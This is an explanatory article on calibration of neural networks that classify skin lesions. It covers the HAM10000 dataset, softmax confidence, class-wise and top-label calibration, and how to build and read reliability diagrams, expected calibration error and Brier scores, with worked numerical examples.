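# Overconfidence in neural networks that classify skin lesions, and reliability diagrams as a check on it

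## Skin-lesion classifiers and what their confidence is supposed to mean

A skin-lesion classifier takes a photograph of a mark on the skin and returns a diagnosis, such as melanoma or benign mole, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of photographs with known diagnoses. People read the confidence as a probability, so they expect diagnoses given 0.9 to be right nine times in ten. If those diagnoses are right only seven times in ten, the network is overconfident. Researchers check for this with a reliability diagram, which plots the stated probability against the share of diagnoses that were correct. Overconfidence matters because a doctor may rely on the number when deciding whether to remove a lesion, send the patient to a specialist or do nothing.

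### What a dermatoscope shows

Many of these networks work on images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light. The outermost layer of skin reflects a lot of light, and the glare hides what lies beneath. *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma* describes two ways to remove it: the doctor puts fluid between the lens and the skin, or a polarising filter in the instrument blocks the reflected light. The doctor can then see structures that the naked eye misses, including a mesh of pigment, dots, streaks and small blood vessels. According to *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, clinicians who added dermatoscopy to an ordinary examination raised their sensitivity, the share of melanomas they recognised, from 70.5% to 82.6%.

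That still leaves about one melanoma in six unrecognised, and the proportion missed depends heavily on who examines the lesion. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists recognised 85.7% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 81.3% of the other lesions. For primary care physicians the figures were 49.5% and 91.3%.

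Much of the difficulty comes from naevi, or ordinary benign moles. Naevi and melanomas both grow from melanocytes, the skin's pigment cells, and an early melanoma can be small, featureless and mole-like. Pham and colleagues cite a study of 206 melanomas, some of which doctors found by photographing the same moles repeatedly over months or years. Of the melanomas found this way, 59.2% lacked the conventional signs of melanoma, and doctors detected them only by comparing old and new images. A network that receives a single image cannot make this comparison.

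Examining a removed lesion under a microscope usually settles the diagnosis, though less often than one might expect. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) gave eight expert pathologists the slides and clinical details of 792 lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals had suspected of being melanoma. All eight agreed on 424 of them, or 53.5%. They all agreed on 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas, the earliest kind. The panel disagreed with the original hospital pathologist in 14.9% of cases. These lesions were suspicious enough to remove, so agreement over everyday moles is presumably better. But a network's answer is judged correct by comparing it with a recorded diagnosis, and for the hardest lesions that diagnosis is open to dispute.

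### The HAM10000 collection

Much of the research uses HAM10000 ("Human Against Machine with 10000 training images"), a public collection of 10,015 images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler compiled it and described it in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018). The dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna supplied 7,756 of the images, and Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, supplied the other 2,259. The images span 20 years, and the oldest are scans of photographic slides. The dataset groups the diagnoses into seven classes, which cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions that doctors at the two sites see in daily practice.

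| Class | Images | Share | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 6,705 | 66.95% | Benign mole |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 11.11% | Cancer of the pigment cells |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 10.97% | Harmless growths such as "senile warts" and sun spots |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 5.13% | Common cancer that grows locally and rarely spreads |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | 3.27% | Non-invasive lesions that can progress to invasive cancer |
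| Vascular lesion | 142 | 1.42% | Blood-vessel growths and bleeding under the skin |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 1.15% | Benign fibrous nodule |

These shares describe the collection and can't be assumed to match those in any real clinic. The Queensland images come from a primary care practice in a region of heavy sun damage, and 36% of them show naevi and 15% melanomas. The largest Viennese batch, 3,954 images from a system for monitoring moles over time, is 94% naevi and contains 24 melanomas. The Viennese patients attended a specialist centre for people at high risk of melanoma, who often have many moles. The prevalence of melanoma (its share of cases in a population) therefore differs about 25-fold between two parts of the same dataset.

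The labels for 53.3% of the images are based on pathology reports. For the rest, Tschandl and colleagues accepted three other kinds of evidence, all for benign lesions. A naevus counted as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Some benign keratoses on the face were diagnosed by confocal microscopy, a laser technique that shows living skin at near-cellular resolution. Some typical benign lesions were labelled because two of the compilers independently gave the same unequivocal diagnosis.

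The compilers also excluded blurred images, lesions with no pigment, and cases with ambiguous pathology, such as those where the pathologist favoured a naevus but could not rule out an early melanoma. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they leave the collection short of the lesions for which a probability near one half would be the right answer.

*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that the 10,015 images show only 7,470 distinct lesions. Most lesions appear once, but 1,956 appear between two and six times, at different angles or magnifications, and images of these lesions make up about 45% of the total. Tschandl and colleagues included the repeats deliberately, as natural variation for a network to learn from. They cause a problem when images of the same lesion are in both the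 training and test sets.

### From image to confidence

Ten thousand images, 115 of them dermatofibromas, is a small set for training a large network from scratch. Researchers therefore start with a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, typically those in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. They then fine-tune it, which means replacing its last layer with one that has an output for each skin diagnosis and continuing the training on skin images. They hope that the edges, textures and colour patterns it learned from photographs of dogs and furniture will also be useful for classifying moles.

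Tschandl and colleagues used fine-tuning themselves to sort more than 30,000 files into dermatoscopic images, close-ups and overviews. They labelled 1,501 files by hand and used them to fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet, which then classified 98.68% of held-out files correctly. Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the pretrained network can change. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) describes a two-stage protocol in which the whole network becomes trainable only in the second stage. The early layers, which hold the most general visual features, then change more slowly than the late ones.

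*Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis, 2026) describes a recent classifier for HAM10000 images. A pretrained network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and a second, smaller network does the same for the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location on the body. A final layer combines both lists into seven raw scores, one for each class.

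Such a raw score is a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₇)]

where zₖ is the logit for class k. Suppose a network gives an image a logit of 4 for naevus, 2.5 for melanoma, 1 for benign keratosis and 0 for each of the other four classes. Softmax yields 0.74 for naevus, 0.17 for melanoma, 0.04 for benign keratosis and a little over 0.01 for each of the rest. The network's prediction is the class with the largest probability, naevus, and its confidence is that largest probability, 0.74.

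Doubling every logit leaves the diagnosis unchanged but raises the probability of naevus to 0.95 and lowers that of melanoma to 0.05. The confidence therefore depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the diagnosis. Nothing in the softmax formula prevents a network from getting its diagnoses right and its confidence badly wrong.

The training loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, ought to prevent this. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example above, if the lesion is a naevus, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.30 to 0.05. If it is a melanoma, doubling them raises the loss from 1.80 to 3.05. Larger logits therefore increase the loss for a wrong diagnosis by much more than they reduce it for a right one.

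Average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's stated probability equals the true frequency. Suppose 100 lesions look alike, 80 of them naevi and 20 melanomas, and the network gives each the same probability q of being a naevus. The average loss is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. At q = 0.99 it rises to 0.93. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that expected cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the stated probabilities match the true ones. That expectation is over the whole population of lesions, but a network trains on a finite sample of it.

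Practitioners also often alter the loss. Pathirana and colleagues showed their network the rare classes more often and penalised mistakes on them more heavily, to stop naevi from dominating the training. This can help a network find rare diseases, but it changes the probability at which the loss is smallest. If mistakes on melanomas counted six times as much in the example of the 100 lesions, the loss would be smallest when the network gave melanoma a probability of 60%, though only 20% of the lesions are melanomas.

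### Three versions of calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a share p are correct. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, we would expect 80 to be correct. A group of predictions is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, the share that is correct, and underconfident if its average confidence is lower. Confidence varies continuously and two images seldom get precisely the same value, so researchers can't check this definition exactly and instead pool predictions with similar confidence.

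This definition covers only the top prediction. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) compares it with two stricter ones. Class-wise calibration applies the test to each class separately, whether or not it is the top prediction. Among all images given a melanoma probability of 0.1, for example, one in ten should be a melanoma. Multiclass calibration applies the test to the entire list of probabilities at once. Among all images given the list (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the seven diagnoses should occur in those proportions. The three definitions are equivalent when there are only two classes, but not when there are seven.

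The results of Pathirana and colleagues show how the top-prediction test can mislead. Their network diagnosed 92.55% of 2,014 test images correctly. Its "naevus" answers were right 97.6% of the time, but its "melanoma" answers were right only 72.2% of the time. If the network had attached a confidence of 0.9255 to every answer, it would have passed the test perfectly, because its confidence would have matched its overall accuracy. Yet a doctor who read "melanoma, 0.93" would have had a diagnosis with only about a 72% chance of being correct. The test would have missed this error because the abundant naevi raised the overall accuracy.

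Kull and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They adjusted a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes until a statistical test at the 1% level no longer detected miscalibration in its top predictions. Its probabilities for one class were still wrong in the same direction across the whole range, and those for another class were wrong in the opposite direction.

The top-prediction version of calibration also ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a road camera system that assigns a 90% probability to there being no living creature ahead. It matters a good deal whether the other 10% is for a person or an animal. Similarly, if a network gives 0.9 to naevus, the remaining 0.1 may concern a doctor if it is on melanoma, but not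 if it is on dermatofibroma, which is benign.

A classifier can pass a class-wise calibration test and still give the wrong probabilities for particular groups of lesions, as a small example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues shows. The example has three classes, which we can think of as melanoma, naevus and benign keratosis. One group of lesions gets the probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3). Another group of the same size gets (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), but the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The true melanoma rates of 0% and 20% average to 10%, so the predicted probability of 0.1 passes the class-wise test. The full example has four more groups, arranged so that every class passes and so does the top prediction. Only a test on the whole list of probabilities detects the error.

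The strictest version of calibration is hard to check because it requires so much data. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes it as notoriously difficult to estimate. Rounding each of seven probabilities to the nearest tenth gives 8,008 possible lists that add up to one. If the images in HAM10000 were spread evenly over those lists, each list would have barely more than one image. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) presents class-wise calibration as the weaker alternative that considers each class in isolation, and it is probably the version to ask for when a diagnosis is dangerous, as with melanoma. Vaicenavicius and colleagues observed in 2019 that the widely used checks covered only the top prediction, so calling a network "well calibrated" without further detail may mean less than a clinician would assume.

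### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A network can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a network ignores the image and always outputs the class frequencies of HAM10000: naevus 0.67, melanoma 0.11, benign keratosis 0.11 and so on. On any test set with the same mix of diagnoses, its confidence is 0.67 and its accuracy is 67%. It satisfies all three definitions of calibration but never detects a melanoma. Kull and colleagues and Vaicenavicius and colleagues both use such a constant answer to warn against judging a model by calibration alone.

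The constant answer lacks discrimination, which *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* defines as a model's ability to rank patients correctly with respect to their outcomes. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen lesion of another kind, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the constant answer scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

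A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking lesions correctly but stating the wrong probabilities. Suppose three groups of 100 lesions contain 2, 10 and 40 melanomas, and a model gives the lesions in these groups melanoma probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, respectively. The model ranks the groups correctly by risk. Its AUROC is 0.79, the same as that of a model that stated the true frequencies of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4, because AUROC depends only on order. But its probabilities imply 170 melanomas when there are 52. A doctor who removed every lesion with a stated probability above 0.5 would remove 200 lesions, of which 150 would not be melanomas.

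This example also shows that overstating the risk of melanoma is different from overconfidence. In the first group, the model gives "not melanoma" a probability of 0.8 and is right 98% of the time, so it is underconfident in its top prediction. In the third group, it gives melanoma a probability of 0.9 and is right 40% of the time, so it is severely overconfident.

Medical research tends to focus on discrimination. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for diagnosing appendicitis, notes that the AUROC is the dominant metric in that field, although discrimination alone does not show whether a predicted probability is correct. High accuracy does not show this either. Guo and colleagues compared an early five-layer network with a much deeper, more modern one on everyday images in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence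 was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

In the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the dermatologists had rated how sure they were of each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The expert panel later agreed with 28.6% of the diagnoses rated 1 (only 14 cases) and 81.6% of those rated 5. The ratings separated good diagnoses from doubtful ones quite well, but their calibration can't be checked because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of being right. A network's confidence of 0.8 can be checked, since it is supposed to mean an 80% chance of being right.

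### What the number means for one patient

A melanoma probability of 0.3 from a calibrated network means that three in ten of all the lesions given that probability are melanomas. The probability describes the group, because any single lesion either is a melanoma or is not.

There is also no single correct group in which to place a lesion. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, call this the reference class problem. Every patient belongs to countless groups, and the risk depends on which one is used. A network that receives only the image compares the lesion with others that look like it. One that also receives the patient's age and the lesion's site on the body, like that of Pathirana and colleagues, compares it with a narrower group. The two networks may give different probabilities for the same lesion, and both can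 be calibrated.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much risk estimates for the same patient can differ between models that perform similarly overall. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients, and applied all of them to the same 100 women. Across the whole group the models did well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 and calibration that changed little whichever of these factors varied. But the estimates for a single woman ranged widely. Even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of a woman's estimates spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.99 for one woman. On average, 11% of the models placed a woman's risk on the opposite side of the usual threshold for surgery from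 the majority.

Those models used six clinical measurements, mostly with synthetic training data, so the spread may be larger or smaller for networks that classify skin images. But two such networks can still be equally accurate and equally well calibrated on the same thousand lesions while one gives a particular mole a 5% chance of being melanoma and the other gives it 40%.

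## How a reliability diagram is built and read

Weather forecasters worked out decades ago how to check the calibration of their forecasts. They state probabilities of rain every day and soon learn whether it rained.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five ranges of stated probability and listed how often rain followed the forecasts in each range. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. A reliability diagram turns such a table into a graph. Wilks, in *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts*, credits the diagram to Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977). That paper found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation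 and temperature.

Machine-learning researchers more often cite the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) for the reliability diagram. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, they wrote about the calibration of rain forecasts, but noted that the forecasters could equally be doctors stating the probability that a patient has a particular disorder.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, used the diagram to compare ten machine-learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems, two of them medical. Some methods, such as boosted trees, gave an S-shaped curve because they rarely produced probabilities near 0 or 1. The curves for the neural networks of the time were close to the ideal line and needed little correction. Guo and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that modern networks were overconfident, used a version of the diagram for problems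 with more than two classes, which plots accuracy against confidence in the top prediction. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, describe this as the more common version for such problems.

### Building the diagram step by step

To build the diagram, a researcher runs the network on test images that have known diagnoses and were not used in training. For each image, the researcher records the network's confidence and whether its diagnosis was correct. Which disease the network named doesn't matter at this stage.

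The researcher then sorts the predictions by confidence and divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, or bins, often ten of equal width. Each bin yields two numbers:

accuracy of bin m = correct diagnoses in the bin / images in the bin

mean confidence of bin m = sum of the confidences in the bin / images in the bin

Each bin becomes a point on the graph, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks where the two are equal, and the points of a calibrated network lie on or near it.

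Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 test images, each with a confidence above 0.5, with the results below. The expected number of correct diagnoses is the number of images multiplied by their mean confidence.

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Expected correct | Actually correct | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
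| 0.6–0.7 | 80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 52 | 44 | 8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 110 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 82.5 | 66 | 16.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 150 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 127.5 | 108 | 19.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 588 | 546 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.883 | 0.791 | 0.092 | 883 | 791 | 92 |

The diagram has five points, from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.98, 0.91), all below the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence (Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani, 2022, *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*). The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

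The points rise from left to right, so higher confidence still goes with a better chance of being right. A doctor could use these confidences to decide which diagnoses to double-check first. But they would mislead a doctor who read them as the actual chance of being right, most of all near the top of the scale. In the last bin, the network's confidence implies a 2% error rate, but the actual rate is 9%, so it makes 54 mistakes instead of 12, or 4.5 times as many. Yet this bin has the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the five. The 0.7–0.8 bin has the largest gap, but there the network makes 44 mistakes against an expected 27.5, or 1.6 times as many.

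The bins below 0.5 are empty in this example, but a seven-class network can have predictions there because its top probability can be as low as one seventh, or about 0.14. With only two classes, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so the left half of the diagram stays empty.

Many published diagrams use bars instead of points. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that some researchers plot accuracy against the midpoint of each bin instead of its mean confidence. Here, the last bin has a midpoint of 0.95, so plotting against the midpoint would make its gap appear to be 0.04 instead of 0.07.

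Researchers can also give every bin the same number of images. Five bins of 200 would split the 600 most confident predictions among three bins and the other 400 between two. The choice of bins can noticeably change the diagram, so a paper should state which bins it used.

The points alone don't show how many images are in each bin. In the example, one of the five points represents 60% of the images, so a reader who gave them all equal weight would misjudge the network. Brier made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that judging how useful forecasts are also requires knowing how often each probability was issued. Weather services therefore pair each reliability diagram with a chart of how often the forecasts used each level of probability, as Britain's Met Office does in *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to its long-range forecasts. Guo and colleagues likewise placed a histogram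 of confidences above each of their diagrams.

### Expected and maximum calibration error

Researchers who compare dozens of networks usually want one number for each. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps over the bins and weights each gap by the bin's share of the images:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of images in bin m and n is the total. In the example this is

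0.06 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.13 + 0.60 × 0.07 = 0.092.

The last bin contributes 0.042, nearly half of the total, because it holds so many images.

The ECE can also be calculated by counting diagnoses. The network's mean confidence is 88.3%, so 883 of the 1,000 diagnoses would be correct if its confidences were right. Only 791 are, an accuracy of 79.1%. The difference is 92 diagnoses, which gives an ECE of 0.092 per image.

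The two figures agree because the network is overconfident in every bin. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, but in the overall averages, overconfidence in one bin can offset underconfidence in another. If the network had been right on 98% of the images in the 0.8–0.9 bin instead of 72%, that bin would still have a gap of 0.13, but on the underconfident side. The ECE would still be 0.092, but overall accuracy would rise to 83.0% and the difference between mean confidence and accuracy would shrink to 5.3 percentage points. The ECE is therefore never smaller than the overall difference, and the two are equal only when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign.

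An ECE of 0.092 could also come from a network that was underconfident throughout. A reader needs the diagram, or at least the mean confidence and the accuracy, to tell whether the network was overconfident or underconfident.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in the example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where people may care more about the worst case than the average. It doesn't depend on how many images are in the bin, so a handful of unusual images can determine it. In the example it comes from the 0.7–0.8 bin, which has 110 images, but most of the unexpected mistakes are in other bins.

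### Plotting the probability of one disease

In the version of the diagram that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used, and that medical statisticians still prefer, the horizontal axis shows the stated probability of one disease, and the vertical axis shows how often that disease was present. This version checks class-wise calibration, so the diagram for melanoma includes every image, whatever diagnosis the network ranked highest.

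A confidence diagram shows how often the network is right at a given level of confidence in its answer. A doctor deciding whether to remove a mole instead needs to know what fraction of lesions with a given melanoma probability are melanomas. The relevant probabilities are often low, because missing a cancer is usually much worse than operating on a harmless growth. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ovarian tumours, for which the recommended threshold for more extensive surgery is often a 10% probability of cancer. A confidence diagram groups a lesion with a 10% melanoma probability by the network's confidence in some other diagnosis.

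Suppose the melanoma probabilities for the same 1,000 images are as follows.

| Stated melanoma probability | Images | Mean stated probability | Observed frequency | Expected melanomas | Actual melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 800 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 28 | 20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 54 | 42 |
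| All | 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 136 | 136 |

A point below the diagonal now means that the network overstates the risk of melanoma, and a point above it means that the network understates the risk. This curve starts slightly above the diagonal, crosses it at 0.3 and ends well below it. Forecasters also call this pattern overconfidence, since the network is too sure that some lesions are melanomas and that others are not. Wilks describes an overconfident forecaster's probabilities as too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones, which makes the curve flatter than the diagonal.

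This does not show in the overall averages, because the predicted probabilities add up to 136 melanomas, which is the actual number. The lowest bin has 24 more melanomas than predicted, which cancels the shortfall in the top three bins.

That lowest bin may matter most for patients. It contains 40 melanomas, to which the network gave an average melanoma probability of about 2% if they were typical of the bin. In the confidence diagram, they count as wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish them from a harmless keratosis that the network mistook for a naevus.

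A medical model whose curve lies below the diagonal overstates risk, which can lead to more patients being selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. When researchers tested them on two million British patients, their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the first was well calibrated and the second overstated the risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other model 206.

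The same paper describes the calibration slope, which measures how flat the curve is. The slope is 1 when the probabilities are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. A model for blocked heart arteries, built on patients from 18 European and American centres, had a slope of 0.63 when researchers applied it to 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

A seven-class network needs seven of these diagrams, one for each diagnosis. Vasilev and D'yakonov consider them more informative than the confidence diagram, though impractical for a problem with a thousand classes. With seven classes, a lack of cases is more likely to be the problem. The 2019 paper mentions a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise curve. A random fifth of HAM10000 would contain about 220 images of melanoma, which is just enough if each image counted as a separate patient. It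 would contain only 23 images of dermatofibroma.

### The Brier score

Neither kind of diagram, nor the ECE, measures how well a network separates one lesion from another. The Brier score, which Brier proposed for rain forecasts in the same 1950 paper, is sensitive to both separation and calibration. For each image, it takes the difference between the probability of each class and what turned out to be true (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), squares these differences and adds them up. The score is the average over all images:

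Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where pᵢₖ is the probability that image i belongs to class k, and yᵢₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. The network from the earlier softmax example, which gave 0.74 to naevus and 0.17 to melanoma, would score about 0.10 on that image if the lesion was a naevus and about 1.2 if it was a melanoma. For a yes-or-no event, most researchers now use a single squared difference, (p − y)², which halves the score and makes 1 the worst result.

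Brier scored ten real rain forecasts at 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have had an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.42.

The same thing can happen with the 1,000 test images. Take the event "the network's diagnosis is correct", score it on the scale from 0 to 1, and assume for simplicity that every image has the mean confidence of its bin. In a bin with confidence c and accuracy a, the average squared difference is

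a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The term (c − a)² is the squared calibration gap. The term a(1 − a) depends only on accuracy, and is small when nearly all the diagnoses in the bin are right or nearly all are wrong. Averaged over the five bins, weighted by bin size, the gap term is 0.0094 and the accuracy term is 0.1404, so the Brier score is 0.1498. Statisticians call these two parts calibration and refinement. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that a similar split exists for every strictly proper score. A strictly proper score, such as cross-entropy, is one that is best on average only when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

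Suppose a second network makes the same diagnoses but gives each a confidence of 0.791. Its ECE is zero, much better than the original's 0.092, but a confidence that is the same for every image can't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to check. Its Brier score is 0.791 × 0.209 = 0.1653, which is worse than the original's 0.1498. The original network's confidences are too high, but they separate safer diagnoses from riskier ones, which improves its Brier score.

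Foster and Hart (2022) point out that a calibration score can always be made arbitrarily small, so it is a poor test of expertise, and they recommend the Brier score instead. The two parts of the Brier score, reliability and the power to separate cases, call for different remedies. Zhu and Ebert, who specialise in checking weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair a forecast's reliability in principle but cannot improve its power to separate cases. Replacing each confidence in the example with the accuracy of its bin would lower the Brier score from 0.1498 to 0.1404. Lowering it further would require a network that was better at telling right diagnoses from doubtful ones.

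This also means that the Brier score is rather insensitive to overconfidence. Miscalibration accounts for only 6% of the score in the example, even though the most confident diagnoses are wrong 4.5 times as often as their stated confidence implies. A network could become more overconfident and still get a better Brier score if it also became more accurate. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues class the Brier score as an "overall" measure, one that mixes calibration with discrimination. Their list of essential items to report includes the AUROC and a calibration plot but not the Brier score.

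Brier scores from different clinics are also hard to compare, because the score depends on prevalence. A model that gave every lesion a melanoma probability equal to the prevalence would score 0.13 on the Queensland part of HAM10000 and 0.006 on the large batch from the Viennese mole-monitoring system.

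## What a reliability diagram can hide

Each point in a reliability diagram is an average over the images in one bin. A network can be badly wrong about some of those images while the average looks fine. When a bin has few images, its point can also land on or off the diagonal by chance.

### Averaging over diagnoses

Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 test images a confidence of 0.90. It classifies 100 of them as melanoma, 72 of them correctly, and the other 900 as naevus, 828 of them correctly. In total, 900 classifications are correct, so the diagram has one point, on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. But the network is overconfident by 18 percentage points in its melanoma diagnoses and underconfident by 2 points in its naevus diagnoses. The two errors cancel because there are nine times as many naevus diagnoses.

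Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give a more extreme example. A network names two diseases equally often, always with a confidence of 0.6. One diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the other is always right, yet the ECE is again zero. A patient given the first diagnosis would learn only that, among everyone told they had some disease with confidence 0.6, 60% had the disease they were told about. The patient would rather know how many of the people given the same diagnosis actually had that disease. Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose a stricter condition, top-label calibration:

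P(correct | diagnosis = d, confidence = p) = p, for every diagnosis d and every p.

One test used a standard network to sort everyday photographs into ten classes. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the point lay almost on the diagonal. Among these predictions, though, the network was right about 20% of the time when it named one class and about 90% when it named another. Across four networks, an expected calibration error (ECE) that treated each predicted class separately was often two to three times the usual ECE.

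Even a number calculated this way can make the problem look small. In the melanoma example it would be 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.036, because only a tenth of the images have the large error. A class-wise diagram, which plots melanoma by itself, is safer. It would put the 100 images at a stated probability of 0.90 and an observed frequency of 0.72, well below the diagonal. It would also include the 900 images that the network called naevus, whose melanoma probability can be at most 0.10, and show what fraction of them were melanomas.

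Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, advises forecasters to sort their forecasts into groups and check the reliability of each group. For skin lesions, the groups could be clinics. Melanoma prevalence differs so much between the sources of HAM10000 that a network could overstate the risk in one place and understate it in another without the combined diagram showing either error.

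### Chance in small bins

Separate diagrams have fewer images per point, and that makes each point less certain. If a network's true accuracy in a bin is a and the bin has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy, or its typical error due to chance, is

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n).

For 20 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. The network will get between 13 and 19 of the 20 right about 96% of the time, which puts the point on the diagram anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would require 400 images.

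*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars to help readers judge whether a point could be off the diagonal by chance. To draw them, a researcher assumes that the stated probabilities are correct and simulates the results many times, so an image with a confidence of 0.8 counts as correct in about 80% of the simulations. Each bin's bar covers most of its simulated accuracies, often the middle 90% or 95%. If the network is calibrated, a point is unlikely to fall outside its bar.

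The table shows approximate 95% bars for the overconfident five-bin network from the previous section.

| Mean confidence | Images | Consistency bar | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 60 | 0.42–0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 | 80 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 110 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 0.79–0.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 600 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91 |

The network is clearly overconfident in the top three bins. The gaps of 0.10 in the other two could be due to chance, although the second is right at the edge of its error bar. The gap in the last bin is the smallest but the best established, because that bin has 600 images.

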